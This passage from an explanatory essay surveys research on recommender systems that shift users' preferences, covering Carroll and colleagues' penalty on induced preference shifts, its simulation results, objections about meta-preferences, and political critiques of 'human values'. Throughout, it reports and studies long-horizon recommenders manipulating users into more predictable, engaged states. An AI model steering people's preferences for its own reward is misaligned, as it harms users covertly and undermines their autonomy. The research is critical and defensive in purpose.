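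A music feed that broadens taste is harder to classify. Suppose it adds a little jazz to a rock fan's playlists, and a year later he loves jazz, probably without having noticed the influence. A long-horizon system might have an incentive to do this, because people with broader tastes may get bored less quickly. Some researchers would count any intentional influence as manipulation, which would include both this feed and the maths software. If manipulation requires harm, the feed is not manipulative, since it is hard to see how he is worse off. Asking him beforehand whether he wanted his tastes to change, which is a question about his meta-preferences, would remove most of the doubt.

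Finally, suppose a man annoyed about a new parking charge clicks on a post about it. His feed shows him more such posts, and six months later he is furious with the council and no longer speaks to a neighbour who works there. He is worse off and doesn't know that the feed contributed. If a long-horizon recommender did this because furious users come back every day, it meets all four conditions.

If the ranker was myopic, it picked each post because the man was likely to reply to it that day, and his mood six months later did not affect its score. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that a system can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward. No such path runs through the man's later anger, so the ranker could not have intended it. It could have intended his angry reply that day, because the reply was on the path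 to its reward. Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that the spread of angry posts and clickbait comes partly from one-step manipulation of this kind.

The man is equally furious whether the feed is long-horizon or myopic. Requiring intent is useful for engineers because a path-specific objective could help with the long-horizon feed but not the myopic one. Covertness and harm matter more to the man than intent does.

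Covertness and harm are both hard to measure. Most people don't know how their feeds work, so almost any recommender is covert to some degree, and it isn't clear how much users must understand before it no longer is. Judging harm requires a baseline, and Carroll and colleagues note that the answer could depend on whether the baseline is random posts, a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no app.

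### Evidence from deployed systems

All the experiments in this section are simulations whose designers chose the rules for how users change. This is also true of later work. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), Sparr deliberately rewarded simulated recommenders for shifting political beliefs, and said he wasn't trying to prove that this happens now. Newer models also allow users to resist. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), some users ignore recommendations to protect their opinions, which would make changing them less profitable.

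No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a deployed recommender choosing items because they make people easier to engage, though there is good evidence that companies reward engagement beyond the next click. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest has deployed rewards for longer-term engagement on several parts of its service, and that they raised engagement and retention in live tests. One reward is for getting people to use Pinterest in ways that go beyond their established interests. This resembles the music example, except that Pinterest chose the goal openly. The system seems to add forecasts of later engagement to its ranking without planning a sequence of posts, so its incentive to change people is probably weaker than in the simulations.

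It is easy to mistake a lasting change in what people watch for a change in their tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses a field experiment in which a temporary campaign promoted one category of content, and users' feeds stayed different after it ended. The paper's explanation is that the recommender had underestimated users' interest in the category, so it rarely showed it and collected little data that could correct its estimate. The campaign provided that data. If we knew only that people kept watching more of the category, we couldn't tell whether the campaign had changed their tastes or revealed an interest they already had.

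An older study of more than 50,000 Amazon users, republished by HackerNoon, found that it had become harder over time for them to change their preferences. The study cautions that its selection of users makes the finding difficult to generalize to other customers. The finding also doesn't show that Amazon's system gained from the change.

The direct test, taken from Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, would be to train the same recommender with and without credit for its effects on users' interests and see whether its choices differ. A platform could attempt this with its own data and models, but Carroll and colleagues note that a company has little reason to publish proof that its product manipulates people.

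## Estimating and penalizing shifts in users' preferences

To avoid launching a feed that manipulates people, a company would need to forecast how a new recommender would change their preferences and have some way to tell which changes to worry about. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) tries to provide both.

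Krueger and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh and Evans, wrote by hand the rules for how their simulated users change. Carroll and colleagues wanted a model to learn those rules from the records every platform already keeps of what it showed each user and what the user chose.

### Preferences as vectors

Carroll and colleagues describe a user's preferences at time t as a vector uₜ, which is a list of numbers, and each item as a vector x of the same length. Engagement is their product:

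engagement = uₜ · x

For example, suppose the vectors have one entry for cookery and one for politics. A woman with preferences (0.8, 0.6) gets 0.8 from a recipe video at (1, 0) and 0.6 from a political speech at (0, 1). She gets 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 from a video about food prices at (0.6, 0.8). If months of food-price videos move her preferences to (0, 1), she then gets 1 from the speech and 0 from the recipe video.

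In the experiments, every vector has length 1, so each user's preferences are a point on a circle. An item in the same direction scores 1, an item at right angles scores 0, and an item in the opposite direction scores −1.

The platform never sees uₜ. To work back to it from people's choices, Carroll and colleagues assume a formula for how people choose:

chance of choosing an item ∝ its share of the feed × e^(β × engagement)

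The share matters because choosing a recipe from a feed that is almost all recipes is weak evidence of what a person likes. β measures how consistently people pick what suits them. Suppose half of a feed is recipes worth 0.9 to the woman and half is speeches worth 0.2. With β = 1, she picks a recipe 67% of the time. With β = 4, she picks one 94% of the time, and her average engagement rises from 0.67 to 0.86. Users with a high β are more profitable because their choices are more predictable.

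### Forecasting an untried recommender

The model takes a user's past feeds and choices as input and outputs probabilities for her current preferences. The choice formula uses these to predict what she will pick next. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit what users picked, so it doesn't require data labeled with their preferences.

A company could then try out a new recommender on the model:

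1. The model estimates the user's current preferences from her history.
2. The new recommender produces a feed for her.
3. The model simulates a choice from that feed.
4. The simulated feed and choice become part of her history, and the process starts again.

Repeating this many times and averaging the results gives a forecast of where her preferences would go.

This forecast starts from users' current preferences, which earlier recommenders may already have changed. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a second model to estimate people's initial preferences from their later behaviour, and a third to estimate how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. The third model's estimates were somewhat less accurate than the others.

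Forecasts of the next step were almost as good as an exact calculation that used the simulated users' true rules. When Carroll and colleagues gave the model a wrong choice formula, its estimates of preferences and its predictions of choices both got worse. A real company can check predictions of choices, so it might notice that its formula was wrong. But two different sets of preferences can lead to exactly the same choices, and then no amount of choice data would show which set is right.

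### Safe shifts

A forecast doesn't show whether a change is bad. Carroll and colleagues didn't try to define bad changes. They listed a few kinds of change that they were fairly willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and flagged anything that differed a lot from them. They used two baselines:

- Initial preferences: the user stays exactly as the recommender first found her. Carroll and colleagues call this very crude.
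- Natural preference shifts: the user changes as she would have done without the recommender's influence. Ideally, this would mean a user who could see all the content there is and choose freely from it. No such person exists, so they used the changes that happen when a recommender shows random items.

A random feed also influences people. If a third of the posts on a platform are angry, about a third of a random feed will be angry too, and any effect this has on users counts as natural. The simulation avoided this problem because its content was spread evenly around the circle.

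To measure how far a recommender's effects are from a safe shift, Carroll and colleagues take each item the user chose and ask how much more it is worth to her now than it would have been under the safe preferences. They add up the differences:

D = Σₜ (xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ)

An item worth 0.9 to the user as changed and 0.2 to the user as first found adds 0.7.

D measures how much of a user's engagement depends on the change in her preferences, although it is called a distance. Suppose her preferences move from 130° to 190° on the circle and she then picks an item at 160°. The item is 30° from both points, so it is worth 0.87 under both sets of preferences and adds nothing to D, even though she has moved 60°. D can also be negative, if her choices suit her old preferences better than her new ones.

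The penalized recommender maximizes engagement minus a multiple of D for each baseline. This amounts to scoring each item by a weighted sum of its value under the user's current, initial and natural preferences. The experiments weighted the three equally. Suppose an angry video has a value of 0.9 under a user's current preferences, 0.2 under her initial ones and 0.1 under her natural ones, for a total of 1.2. A gardening video with values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6 totals 1.9, so the recommender chooses the gardening video if the two have the same later effects.

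### The experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested this approach on simulated users because they needed to know the true preferences to check the estimates. They generated 10,000 interaction histories of ten steps each and used 7,500 to train the models and the rest to check them. Half of the histories came from a recommender that mostly showed the full mix of content, much as the random baseline does. The training data therefore included plenty of examples resembling the natural shifts the model later had to estimate. A real platform's records might be less helpful.

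The simulated users shift their preferences toward what they expect to see, partly because wanting those items is more convenient. They also overestimate how common the dominant kind of item will be. If 60% of a feed is one kind of item and 40% is another, they expect 77% of the next feed to be the first kind. A recommender can therefore shift their preferences by showing them narrow feeds.

Users' preferences started at around 130° on the circle. Users' choices were more predictable at 80° (β = 1) and 270° (β = 4) than in the areas around those points. Under random feeds, preferences tended to drift toward 80°. A recommender optimized for engagement had an incentive to move them to 270° instead.

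Each recommender chose among six types of feed, each concentrated on a different part of the circle. Carroll and colleagues trained myopic and long-horizon versions, with and without the penalty. The scores are totals over a user's whole history with the recommender:

| | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement (current preferences) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
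| Worth under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Worth under natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by gathering users in one part of the circle, far from where they began. Their choices there would have had no value under their initial preferences, and negative value under the preferences they would have developed with random feeds. This recommender would have ranked best of the four on engagement alone.

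The myopic ranker pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly, even though it had no incentive to change them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their own method.

The penalty cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%, but left it less than 8% below the ordinary myopic ranker, which may be the more relevant comparison for a company that now ranks myopically. The items users chose suited their initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), so the recommender seems to have kept catering to users' old tastes while those tastes changed a little. The penalized myopic ranker scored better than the unpenalized one on all three measures, including engagement. This was probably luck, since a myopic system can't plan for the effects of its choices, and Carroll and colleagues call its behaviour somewhat arbitrary.

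Carroll and colleagues treat the sum as a better stand-in for true value than any single score, but it is also what the penalized recommenders were trained to maximize. The recommenders' higher sums therefore show that the training worked, not that users were better off.

A real company couldn't train on users' true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the long-horizon experiment using only the learned model of users. The penalized recommender did nearly as well as before, with a true sum of 15.52. The model was much less reliable about the unpenalized recommender, scoring it at 7.17 when its true sum was 3.36. It still ranked the two correctly, but a company that approved any recommender scoring 7 or more would have approved the unpenalized, manipulative one. The model is likely to be worst at judging this kind of system, because a recommender that leads users into unfamiliar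 states produces situations unlike those in the model's training data.

Carroll and colleagues are open about the limits of the work:

- They designed the environment so that manipulation would pay, which won't be true everywhere.
- Real people probably change in more complicated ways, for instance because their beliefs about the world change, and a model might need much more varied data to capture this.
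- The method needs a formula for how people choose, and nobody knows the right one.
- What they call preferences only explains what people do at a given moment, so it may miss what people want in the long run.
- The list of safe shifts is incomplete, so the penalty will sometimes punish a harmless recommender.

Simulated users also had to choose something from every feed, whereas real users can close the app.

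### Welcome shifts and meta-preferences

Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin of University College London objected to the penalty within months. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), they call the reasoning behind it promising but "the execution" lacking. Some people like how a recommender changes them, and a method that looks only at causes and effects can't distinguish them from people who would object.

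One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them. Suppose a recipe site gradually gets this person to enjoy them. A mushroom risotto is now worth 0.8 to this person and would have been worth 0.1 at the start, so it adds 0.7 to D. A furious video that is worth 0.9 to a man now and would have been worth 0.2 at the start also adds 0.7. The only difference between the two cases is whether the person wanted the change, which the formula doesn't include.

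Ashton and Franklin distinguish several kinds of meta-preference. People have attitudes toward their current tastes, as when someone enjoys a film but wishes he didn't. They also have wishes about their future tastes, and they care about what causes their tastes to change. Someone might be happy to develop a love of opera by going to performances with a friend, but unhappy to learn that an app had been nudging him toward it.

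Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more useful than ordinary preferences because they change less. Walking past a burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but it won't stop them wanting to be healthy. A system could learn about users' meta-preferences by telling users what it has inferred, for example that they love 1970s musicals, and asking whether that sounds right. It could also warn users before a recommendation that might change them, as film ratings warn about violence.

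This is a good objection to the penalty but not to the forecasts. A recommender can't warn a woman that a series of videos may make her angrier without a model like Carroll and colleagues' to predict the change. The two proposals fit together fairly well, since the model can forecast the change and the user can say whether she wants it.

Ashton and Franklin admit that asking users has its own problem, because a recommender that must respect meta-preferences could gain by changing those too. If the man with the furious videos comes to believe that only angry people are paying attention, he will consent to more of those videos.

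In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues accept part of the point. They write that using the 2022 method, or Farquhar and colleagues' method, to show that a shift was harmful inevitably involves a debate about values. They also suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answer into account.

### Which version of the user counts

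In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues, again including Russell and Dragan, ask which of a person's preferences an AI system should satisfy when those preferences change over time and the system can influence them. Their theoretical analysis assumes that the designers know all of these preferences perfectly, including how each possible action would alter them, so any remaining problems can't be due to poor estimates.

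In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first and loses 100 points when he sees one, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who gains 100 points from each one after that. He breaks even after two steps and is ahead after three. The original Bob would want the system never to show him this material, even if he came to like it, while the new Bob would always want to see it. No policy is best by both standards, and the mathematics doesn't determine which standard is right.

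The size of a preference shift can't show whether the shift is harmful, because the same numbers can describe a good change or a bad one. Suppose Bob hates the first conspiracy theory he sees but loves the later ones, and a girl hates her first piano lesson just as much but loves every lesson after it. Most people would be glad that somebody made her go.

The paper compares eight definitions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts:

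| Definition | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Ignores what earlier selves thought, so almost any influence can pay |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Can lock people into old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as she would have become without the system | Can't help her improve on that path, and may still change her |
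| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, but the system may not alter how her preferences develop | May leave the system with almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The user now, one step at a time | Still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the user that somebody picks as correct | Somebody has to pick |
| Pareto unambiguous desirability | Every version of the user the system could bring about | Often permits only inaction |

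Long-horizon recommenders are closest to optimizing real-time reward. The 2022 method and the one by Farquhar and colleagues are both listed under natural shifts, though the 2022 method's full objective is in effect the sum of real-time, initial and natural-shifts reward.

Keeping a system close to what a user used to want is safe only if he was right about what he would enjoy, and one of the paper's cases shows why this is a problem for both of the 2022 baselines. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but never gets started. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he would hate being a poet. His initial preferences favour encouraging him, and so do the preferences he would have had without the assistant. A system that followed either would make him a poet and keep him one, and he would be unhappy throughout.

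Carroll and colleagues proposed the last definition in the table themselves. A system meets it only if every possible version of the user would rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as inaction. A feed that removed broken links would probably pass. Recommending conspiracy theories to Bob fails because the original Bob objects, and in his example only inaction passes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when a system has no unambiguously good action, designers should reconsider whether to build it.

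Designers of a feed would also have to decide what counts as doing nothing, which is the same problem as choosing a baseline for judging harm.

The 2024 paper concludes that there may be no definitive answer, and that designers must choose between being very cautious and deciding for themselves which influence is acceptable. It still expresses cautious optimism, since people manage to help their changing friends without a theory of how to do it. It also concedes that its framework can express meta-preferences only indirectly, and suggests that letting people judge the changes themselves might be better. By then Carroll was working with the objectors, and the paper cites a forthcoming article he wrote with Ashton, Franklin and another researcher.

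### Meta-preferences as constraints

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to formalize meta-preferences. They think influence on preferences is unavoidable and often fine, and they criticize Pareto unambiguous desirability because it would probably recommend inaction in most real settings. In their framework, a system pursues its best estimate of the user's well-being, subject to several constraints. One, which resembles the 2022 penalty, limits how far the system may shift preferences compared with a reference system. Another limits conflict among a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. A system might violate this constraint if it encouraged a father to work so many hours for his family's sake that he never saw them.

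A third constraint, reflective endorsement, requires that the user not regret what happened, judging by her final preferences. On its own, this constraint has the same flaw as final reward, because Bob the conspiracy theorist has no regrets. The cap on shifts would have to stop the system from converting him, but it can't distinguish Bob from the girl at the piano any better than D can. Somebody must also set a tolerance for each constraint. Kanwal and Tran describe the framework as a starting point, not a complete formalization.

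A change in what people say they want may also not reflect a real change in their preferences. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies unstable moral judgements and argues that an AI system should follow legitimate changes in a person's moral preferences but might ignore others. Someone who answers a question differently in March and in June may have thought harder about it or may just have been tired in June, and telling these apart requires knowing why the answer changed.

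### Evidence from real users

Nobody appears to have published a test of the 2022 method on real users, and outside researchers rarely have the records it needs. Several studies come close in some respects.

In Porcaro and Gómez (2022), *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, 110 people in Southern Europe received varied recommendations of electronic music every day for 12 weeks. Most hadn't known or liked the genre much. The study found that exposure to some levels of diversity may have made them more open to the genre and weakened stereotypes they held about it. If so, the recommendations changed real people's attitudes in a way that few would call harmful, but that the 2022 penalty on preference shifts would have counted against the recommender.

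Other researchers track preferences in real data without asking how a recommender affected them. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) follows changes in what people read, including one reader whose interest in children's books fell sharply. But *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that this line of work mainly concerns shifts with outside causes, which presumably include a reader's children growing up. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) applied a measure called Barrier-to-Exit to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 and found that customers' preferences became harder to change. The measure describes past changes and doesn't forecast the effects of a new system.

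Language models can now simulate users more cheaply. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 such users browsed a film service that recommended only action and horror. They came to rate those genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages, and tended to rate very different genres lower. Psychologists find a similar effect when people see something repeatedly, but language models are trained on a great deal of writing about how people behave, so the simulated users may be reproducing the effect from that writing.

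The large field experiments on recommenders described in *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) mostly measure clicks, purchases and consumption. In one, Spotify gave some of about 900,000 podcast listeners personalized recommendations and others the most popular podcasts. An experiment like this could test the forecasting half of the 2022 method. A company could train the model on its old records, forecast how each group's choices would develop, and compare the forecasts with what happened. This would check only the forecasts of choices, so the company would still have to ask people whether their preferences had changed and whether they were glad of it.

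## The case that the problem is not a technical one

The research described so far assumes that a better objective or a better model of what users want would improve feeds. Several critics think the problem is not a technical one. Most of them were writing about technical fixes in general or the power of large platforms rather than recommender alignment itself, so their arguments apply to some parts of this research better than others.

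### Advertising and the objective

A company that makes its money from advertising may rank by engagement because engagement is what it wants. If so, the objective is not a mistake, and the company would not use a better one. The remedy would be to change what is profitable, through regulation, competition or different owners.

The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a similar argument about platforms in general in *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). He compares engagement ranking to burning fossil fuels, which makes economic sense only because the people who profit don't pay for the damage. Suppose engagement ranking earns a company $10 per user each year and does $4 of damage to other people, while a gentler ranking earns $9 and does no damage. The gentler ranking is better by $3 overall, but the company will still choose engagement,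 because switching would cost it $1 while other people bear the $4 of damage. A better measure of human values wouldn't change this, but a yearly fine of more than $1 per user for engagement ranking would.

Computer scientist Laura Edelson similarly writes in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that business models drive the design of feeds, and that the safest choices sometimes aren't the most profitable. Even a change that looks like a repair may have a commercial motive. *Agentic AI* (2026) points out that YouTube changed its optimization target while it was working to make its advertising model viable at scale. The change may have served both viewers and advertisers, so the history doesn't show whose interests came first.

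Facebook provides clearer evidence. According to Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the company surveyed users in early 2021 and trained models to classify posts as "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts with higher reach were more likely to be bad. Vendrov and Nixon had expected companies to invest once somebody showed that aligned recommenders were practical and profitable. Facebook's first model was practical and suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker one.

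Narayanan doubts that profit is the whole explanation. Bad press has hurt the platforms, and some of their employees have tried to do better. He thinks they are also held back by their reliance on A/B tests, in which one random group of users gets a change and another doesn't. Suppose a feed spreads lies about an election, and 5% of users quit over the next year because of the press coverage. They quit from both groups, so the test shows no difference between them, however good the company's intentions are.

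In a 2022 survey, Stray and colleagues add that ranking and revenue are often loosely connected. Subscription services mainly need people to stay, many platforms use a separate recommender to choose advertisements, and some news publishers don't run recommenders to make money. This is a good reply for Spotify or the BBC but a weaker one for Facebook, because it can't show advertisements to people who have closed the app.

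Lazar himself raises the best reply when he asks what recommenders should optimize for if they stop optimizing for engagement. A regulator can fine a company for its old objective, but the company will then need a new one, and so would a publicly owned platform. Research on objectives is therefore still useful, though the argument gives good reason to expect companies to ignore much of it. Some experiments have found that ranking can be improved without reducing engagement, and companies have less reason to ignore the research in those cases.

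Competition probably won't solve the problem either. Lazar notes that someone who leaves a large network loses access to everyone on it without gaining a better network, and that Twitter kept much of its importance despite changes that pushed people away. In Carvalho's simulation, users quickly abandoned a bad recommender, but they could do so without leaving their network.

### Whose values

Another objection is that the phrase "human values" hides disagreement about whose values count and who decides. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) comes closest to directing this objection at the research itself, although it discusses social media only briefly. It criticizes value alignment, particularly Russell's proposal that machines learn human preferences from behaviour. Thomas Krendl Gilbert was then at CHAI, so some of the criticism came from inside the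 center. A first version of the paper came out in 2019, before the first academic paper on recommender alignment.

Dobbe and colleagues distinguish uncertainty, where the machine hasn't yet learned a standard that exists, from indeterminacy, where people have no agreed standard for it to learn. For example, suppose a neighbourhood app must fill the top place in its feed with either a funeral notice or a call to a meeting about closing a school. The app could learn that 400 residents prefer the notice and 380 the meeting, but that wouldn't settle whether the majority should decide or whether parents at the school should count for more.

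The philosopher Ruth Chang calls cases like this hard choices, in which neither option is better but it may matter a great deal which one someone picks. Chang wrote about individual decisions, but Dobbe and colleagues apply her idea to groups with different interests and unequal power, which makes the choice political.

They also sort existing research by how it deals with vague concepts. Their illustration is the old puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap, but a word like "toxic" raises the same difficulty for a feed:

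| View of a vague word | Usual response | Where Dobbe and colleagues find it |
|---|---|---|
| It has an exact boundary, even if nobody knows where | Learn people's preferences | Work on value alignment |
| No description can capture it fully | Refuse to build or use the system | Critics who compare facial recognition to plutonium |
| It means whatever a community agrees it means | Aim for equitable outcomes | Fairness research |

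They think each response is partial, so their criticism applies to both the fairness and safety communities. But philosophy and practice seem only loosely connected, since an engineer can train a classifier on people's judgements of toxicity without believing that the word has an exact boundary.

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues had already made a similar argument about fair machine learning, a field they had worked in themselves. They argue that people can't use mathematics to choose between conflicting definitions of fairness. For example, ProPublica called a score for defendants' risk of reoffending unfair because its error rates differed between groups, while the score's maker called it fair because it was equally accurate for each group. Selbst and colleagues think people should be able to keep contesting what fairness means,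 and that fixing one definition in code without an open process violates democratic ideals.

Stray and colleagues concede most of this in their 2021 paper. They say there is no single definition of value, partly because people disagree politically and partly because value depends on context, though they hold that many values are widely shared. They propose participation, including good ways for users to raise new problems. Dobbe and colleagues ask for something very similar, which they call channels for dissent.

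But participation requires somebody to decide who takes part and how much each group counts. In the food bank example from the discussion of that paper, four groups had one vote each, and food bank Y beat X by 5 points to 4. If drivers and donors had two votes each, X would win by 8 to 7. The voting rule does not determine how many votes each group should have.

*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) discusses the related problem of evaluating a recommender for several groups at once, and the values it reviews include the operator's profit and revenue. This is realistic, since a company won't run a recommender that is useless to it, but it also means the evaluation includes the interest that critics blame for engagement ranking. Dobbe and colleagues don't have a formula for this either, and they describe a dilemma between including enough people to make a decision legitimate and being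 able to reach one at all.

### What surrounds the ranker

Selbst and colleagues warn of the "framing trap", which is testing a model for fairness when the larger system containing it is what ought to be fair. Their example is the risk score that a judge sees before deciding whether to release a defendant. Suppose the tool recommends releasing 60% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants. The judge follows every recommendation to release a white defendant but overrules a quarter of those for Black defendants. The court then releases 60% of white defendants and 45% of Black defendants, although the tool would pass a test for equal treatment.

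A recommender is also one part of a larger system that includes the rest of the platform and the people who use it. Lazar (2024), in *Lecture II*, names amplification algorithms as one of three means by which platforms govern public communication, along with architecture and moderation. Users and creators also react to what the platform does. Narayanan gives the example of American politicians who learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. He thinks people who blame either the algorithm or human nature for such behavior are usually wrong, because the two produce it together.

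Such effects can be hard to predict. Narayanan simulated a post that would normally reach most of a network. Cutting each user's chance of seeing it by 10% barely changed its reach, but cutting it by 20% reduced its reach tenfold. He doesn't attach importance to the exact figures.

A simplified calculation suggests why this happens. If each person who sees a post passes it on to 1.2 others on average, cutting that rate by 10% leaves it at 1.08, and the post keeps spreading. Cutting it by 20% leaves it at 0.96, so each round of sharing is smaller than the last, and the post reaches about 25 people for each one who saw it at the start. An engineer who tried the smaller cut and saw no effect would have little idea what the larger one would do.

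*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) goes further, arguing that more data, better predictions or more transparency won't close the gap between engagement and welfare. It also argues that designers can't secure goods such as stable preferences or a diversity of ideas by adding terms to an engagement objective, because these goods depend on feedback loops in the whole system. The second claim is probably too strong, since Carroll and colleagues' penalty on preference shifts is such a term, and in their simulation it kept engagement much closer to what users had originally wanted. But the simulation had no creators, friends or politicians who could react to the new ranking, so it tested only the easier part of the problem.

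A more recent experiment shows how a narrow evaluation can mislead. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) used language models to reorder recommendations based on a person's viewing history. The reordered recommendations matched that history better in meaning and topic, but politically agreeable items also moved higher. A team that measured only personalization would have called this an improvement. However, ordinary measurement revealed the side effect, so researchers can correct some framing mistakes by measuring more things.

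De Troya (2025) takes up the argument about abstraction and notes that passing information between separate fields necessarily simplifies it. For example, an engineer may be given "diversity" as a number to raise, without the political theory that explains when diversity is worth having.

The 2022 survey deliberately left out most questions about interfaces and moderation. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of social media depend on many decisions besides ranking, and that a recommender's effects are hard to separate from the effects of what people create and share. This narrow scope is reasonable if ranking matters and companies can change it.

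Narayanan thinks the choice of algorithm matters, though he doubts that algorithms alone are to blame. By 2016, Instagram's users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, so some method had to choose what they saw. A chronological feed is also an algorithm, and it too favours people who already have a large audience. He thinks recommenders could counteract harmful patterns, but he believes engineers have very little control over the effects of their systems. If he is right, this is a problem for regulators as well as researchers, because the effects of a law that fixed the weight a recommender gives to comments would be just as hard to predict.

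### Power over people's attitudes

Suppose a platform ranks posts to make people feel warmer toward the other political party, and it works. If that party is trying to stop some people from voting, the platform has made those people less alarmed than they ought to be, even though it has reduced affective polarization, one of the outcomes the 2022 survey suggests tracking. Vendrov and Nixon had a similar worry about feeds that suppress justified anger. Even when the aim is good, a platform that can change attitudes on this scale has power that needs justifying.

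Lazar imagines an advanced AI system that governs all public communication, serves people's interests in communicating, distributes the benefits fairly and protects everyone's rights. He argues that we would still have to ask what gives it the right to rule, because many of the questions it settles have no objectively correct answer and someone has to decide them.

He doesn't think users' consent is enough. They have little alternative if they want to reach the people on a platform, and they accept its rules on behalf of others as well as themselves. False claims spread on Facebook can affect an election for voters who have never had an account.

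This argument applies to people who want to repair feeds as well as those who now run them. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (2026) offers a method for steering recommendations toward "global normative objectives" while preserving engagement and personalization. It contrasts this with research that starts from individual users, and gives a news publisher with a mission as an example of who might use the method. Newspaper editors have always had this power, and a reader who dislikes their choices can buy another paper. Using the same method on a platform with two billion users would be much harder to justify.

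Natali Helberger, of the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, had described democratic values that news recommenders might support, including tolerance, participation and deliberation. She later co-wrote the 2022 survey, so she was not an outside critic of this research.

The obvious reply is that every ranking steers people somewhere, and Lazar agrees that "nonintervention is simply not an option". He wants platforms to encourage toleration and mutual trust. To avoid imposing one group's outlook on everyone, he suggests that they promote things people need whatever their other goals, such as accurate information and freedom from abuse. People will still disagree about which posts are abusive, and he thinks only democratic authorization can justify a decision in those cases. Until suitable institutions exist, he would let a competent company that sincerely pursues these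 ends hold temporary authority, because nobody better is available.

Carroll and colleagues' penalty is meant to change people as little as possible, but it doesn't avoid the question of authority either, because somebody has to choose the baseline.

### Proposals for public control

Lazar mainly proposes that democratic governments give platforms a broad mandate and hold them responsible for meeting it, while staying out of day-to-day decisions. He thinks this is broadly what the EU's Digital Services Act is meant to do. The platforms could be public bodies independent of the government, somewhat like the BBC, or they could remain private, with heavy fines and a business model that doesn't depend on engagement and surveillance. He leans toward private platforms because companies tend to make more entertaining services. He also suspects that advertisers would lose little by giving up personal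 targeting, but he offers no figures.

He has reservations about state control. Democracies that take powers over platforms may encourage authoritarian governments to do the same, and EU rules can change what people see in countries that had no vote on them. States also have strong reasons to silence their critics. The R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* (2025) similarly warns that too much regulation of curation "invites government control over the free flow of information", and that many legislative efforts raise serious First Amendment concerns. A mandate that excludes operational decisions reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because a government that can fine a platform for poor information can threaten to do so before an election.

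Users could also decide more directly. Narayanan describes Facebook's survey about what is good for the world as one form of democratic governance, and notes that other forms involve fewer people and more deliberation. A company could bring together 200 randomly chosen users for a weekend, show them how different weights change a feed, and ask them how many likes a reply should be worth. Such a panel would at least have a better claim to answer this question than an engineering team.

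Lazar worries that such exercises will turn into "participation theater". His example is Meta's Oversight Board, which he thinks has made some good judgements, but only on matters Meta lets it consider, and Meta controls what happens afterwards. Dobbe and colleagues suggest questions that would help expose this problem: whether people can make proposals regularly, whether the operator considers and tests them, and whether it keeps people informed. They treat this kind of voice as especially important on social media because leaving has become so hard. They would also keep open the option of not building a system when people continue to object to it.

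Groups of users can sometimes act without anyone's permission. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models people who agree to rate certain items highly instead of leaving them at zero. If 1,000 fans of folk music agree to give a neglected song a 4, the total of all ratings rises by 4,000. A platform that measures its success by this total gains from their campaign, so it has no reason to stop them. Propagandists could use the same tactic, and the platform would have no reason to stop them either.

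Some proposals combine technical and political remedies. *Accountability Infrastructure* (2023), which proposes limits on platform optimization to protect population health, cites both *Hard Choices* and Stray's work on community well-being. Harvard's Belfer Center counts recommenders that optimize for human values among the possible solutions. It warns that they usually bring trade-offs and unforeseen consequences, and expects that government regulation will also be needed.

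### The word "alignment"

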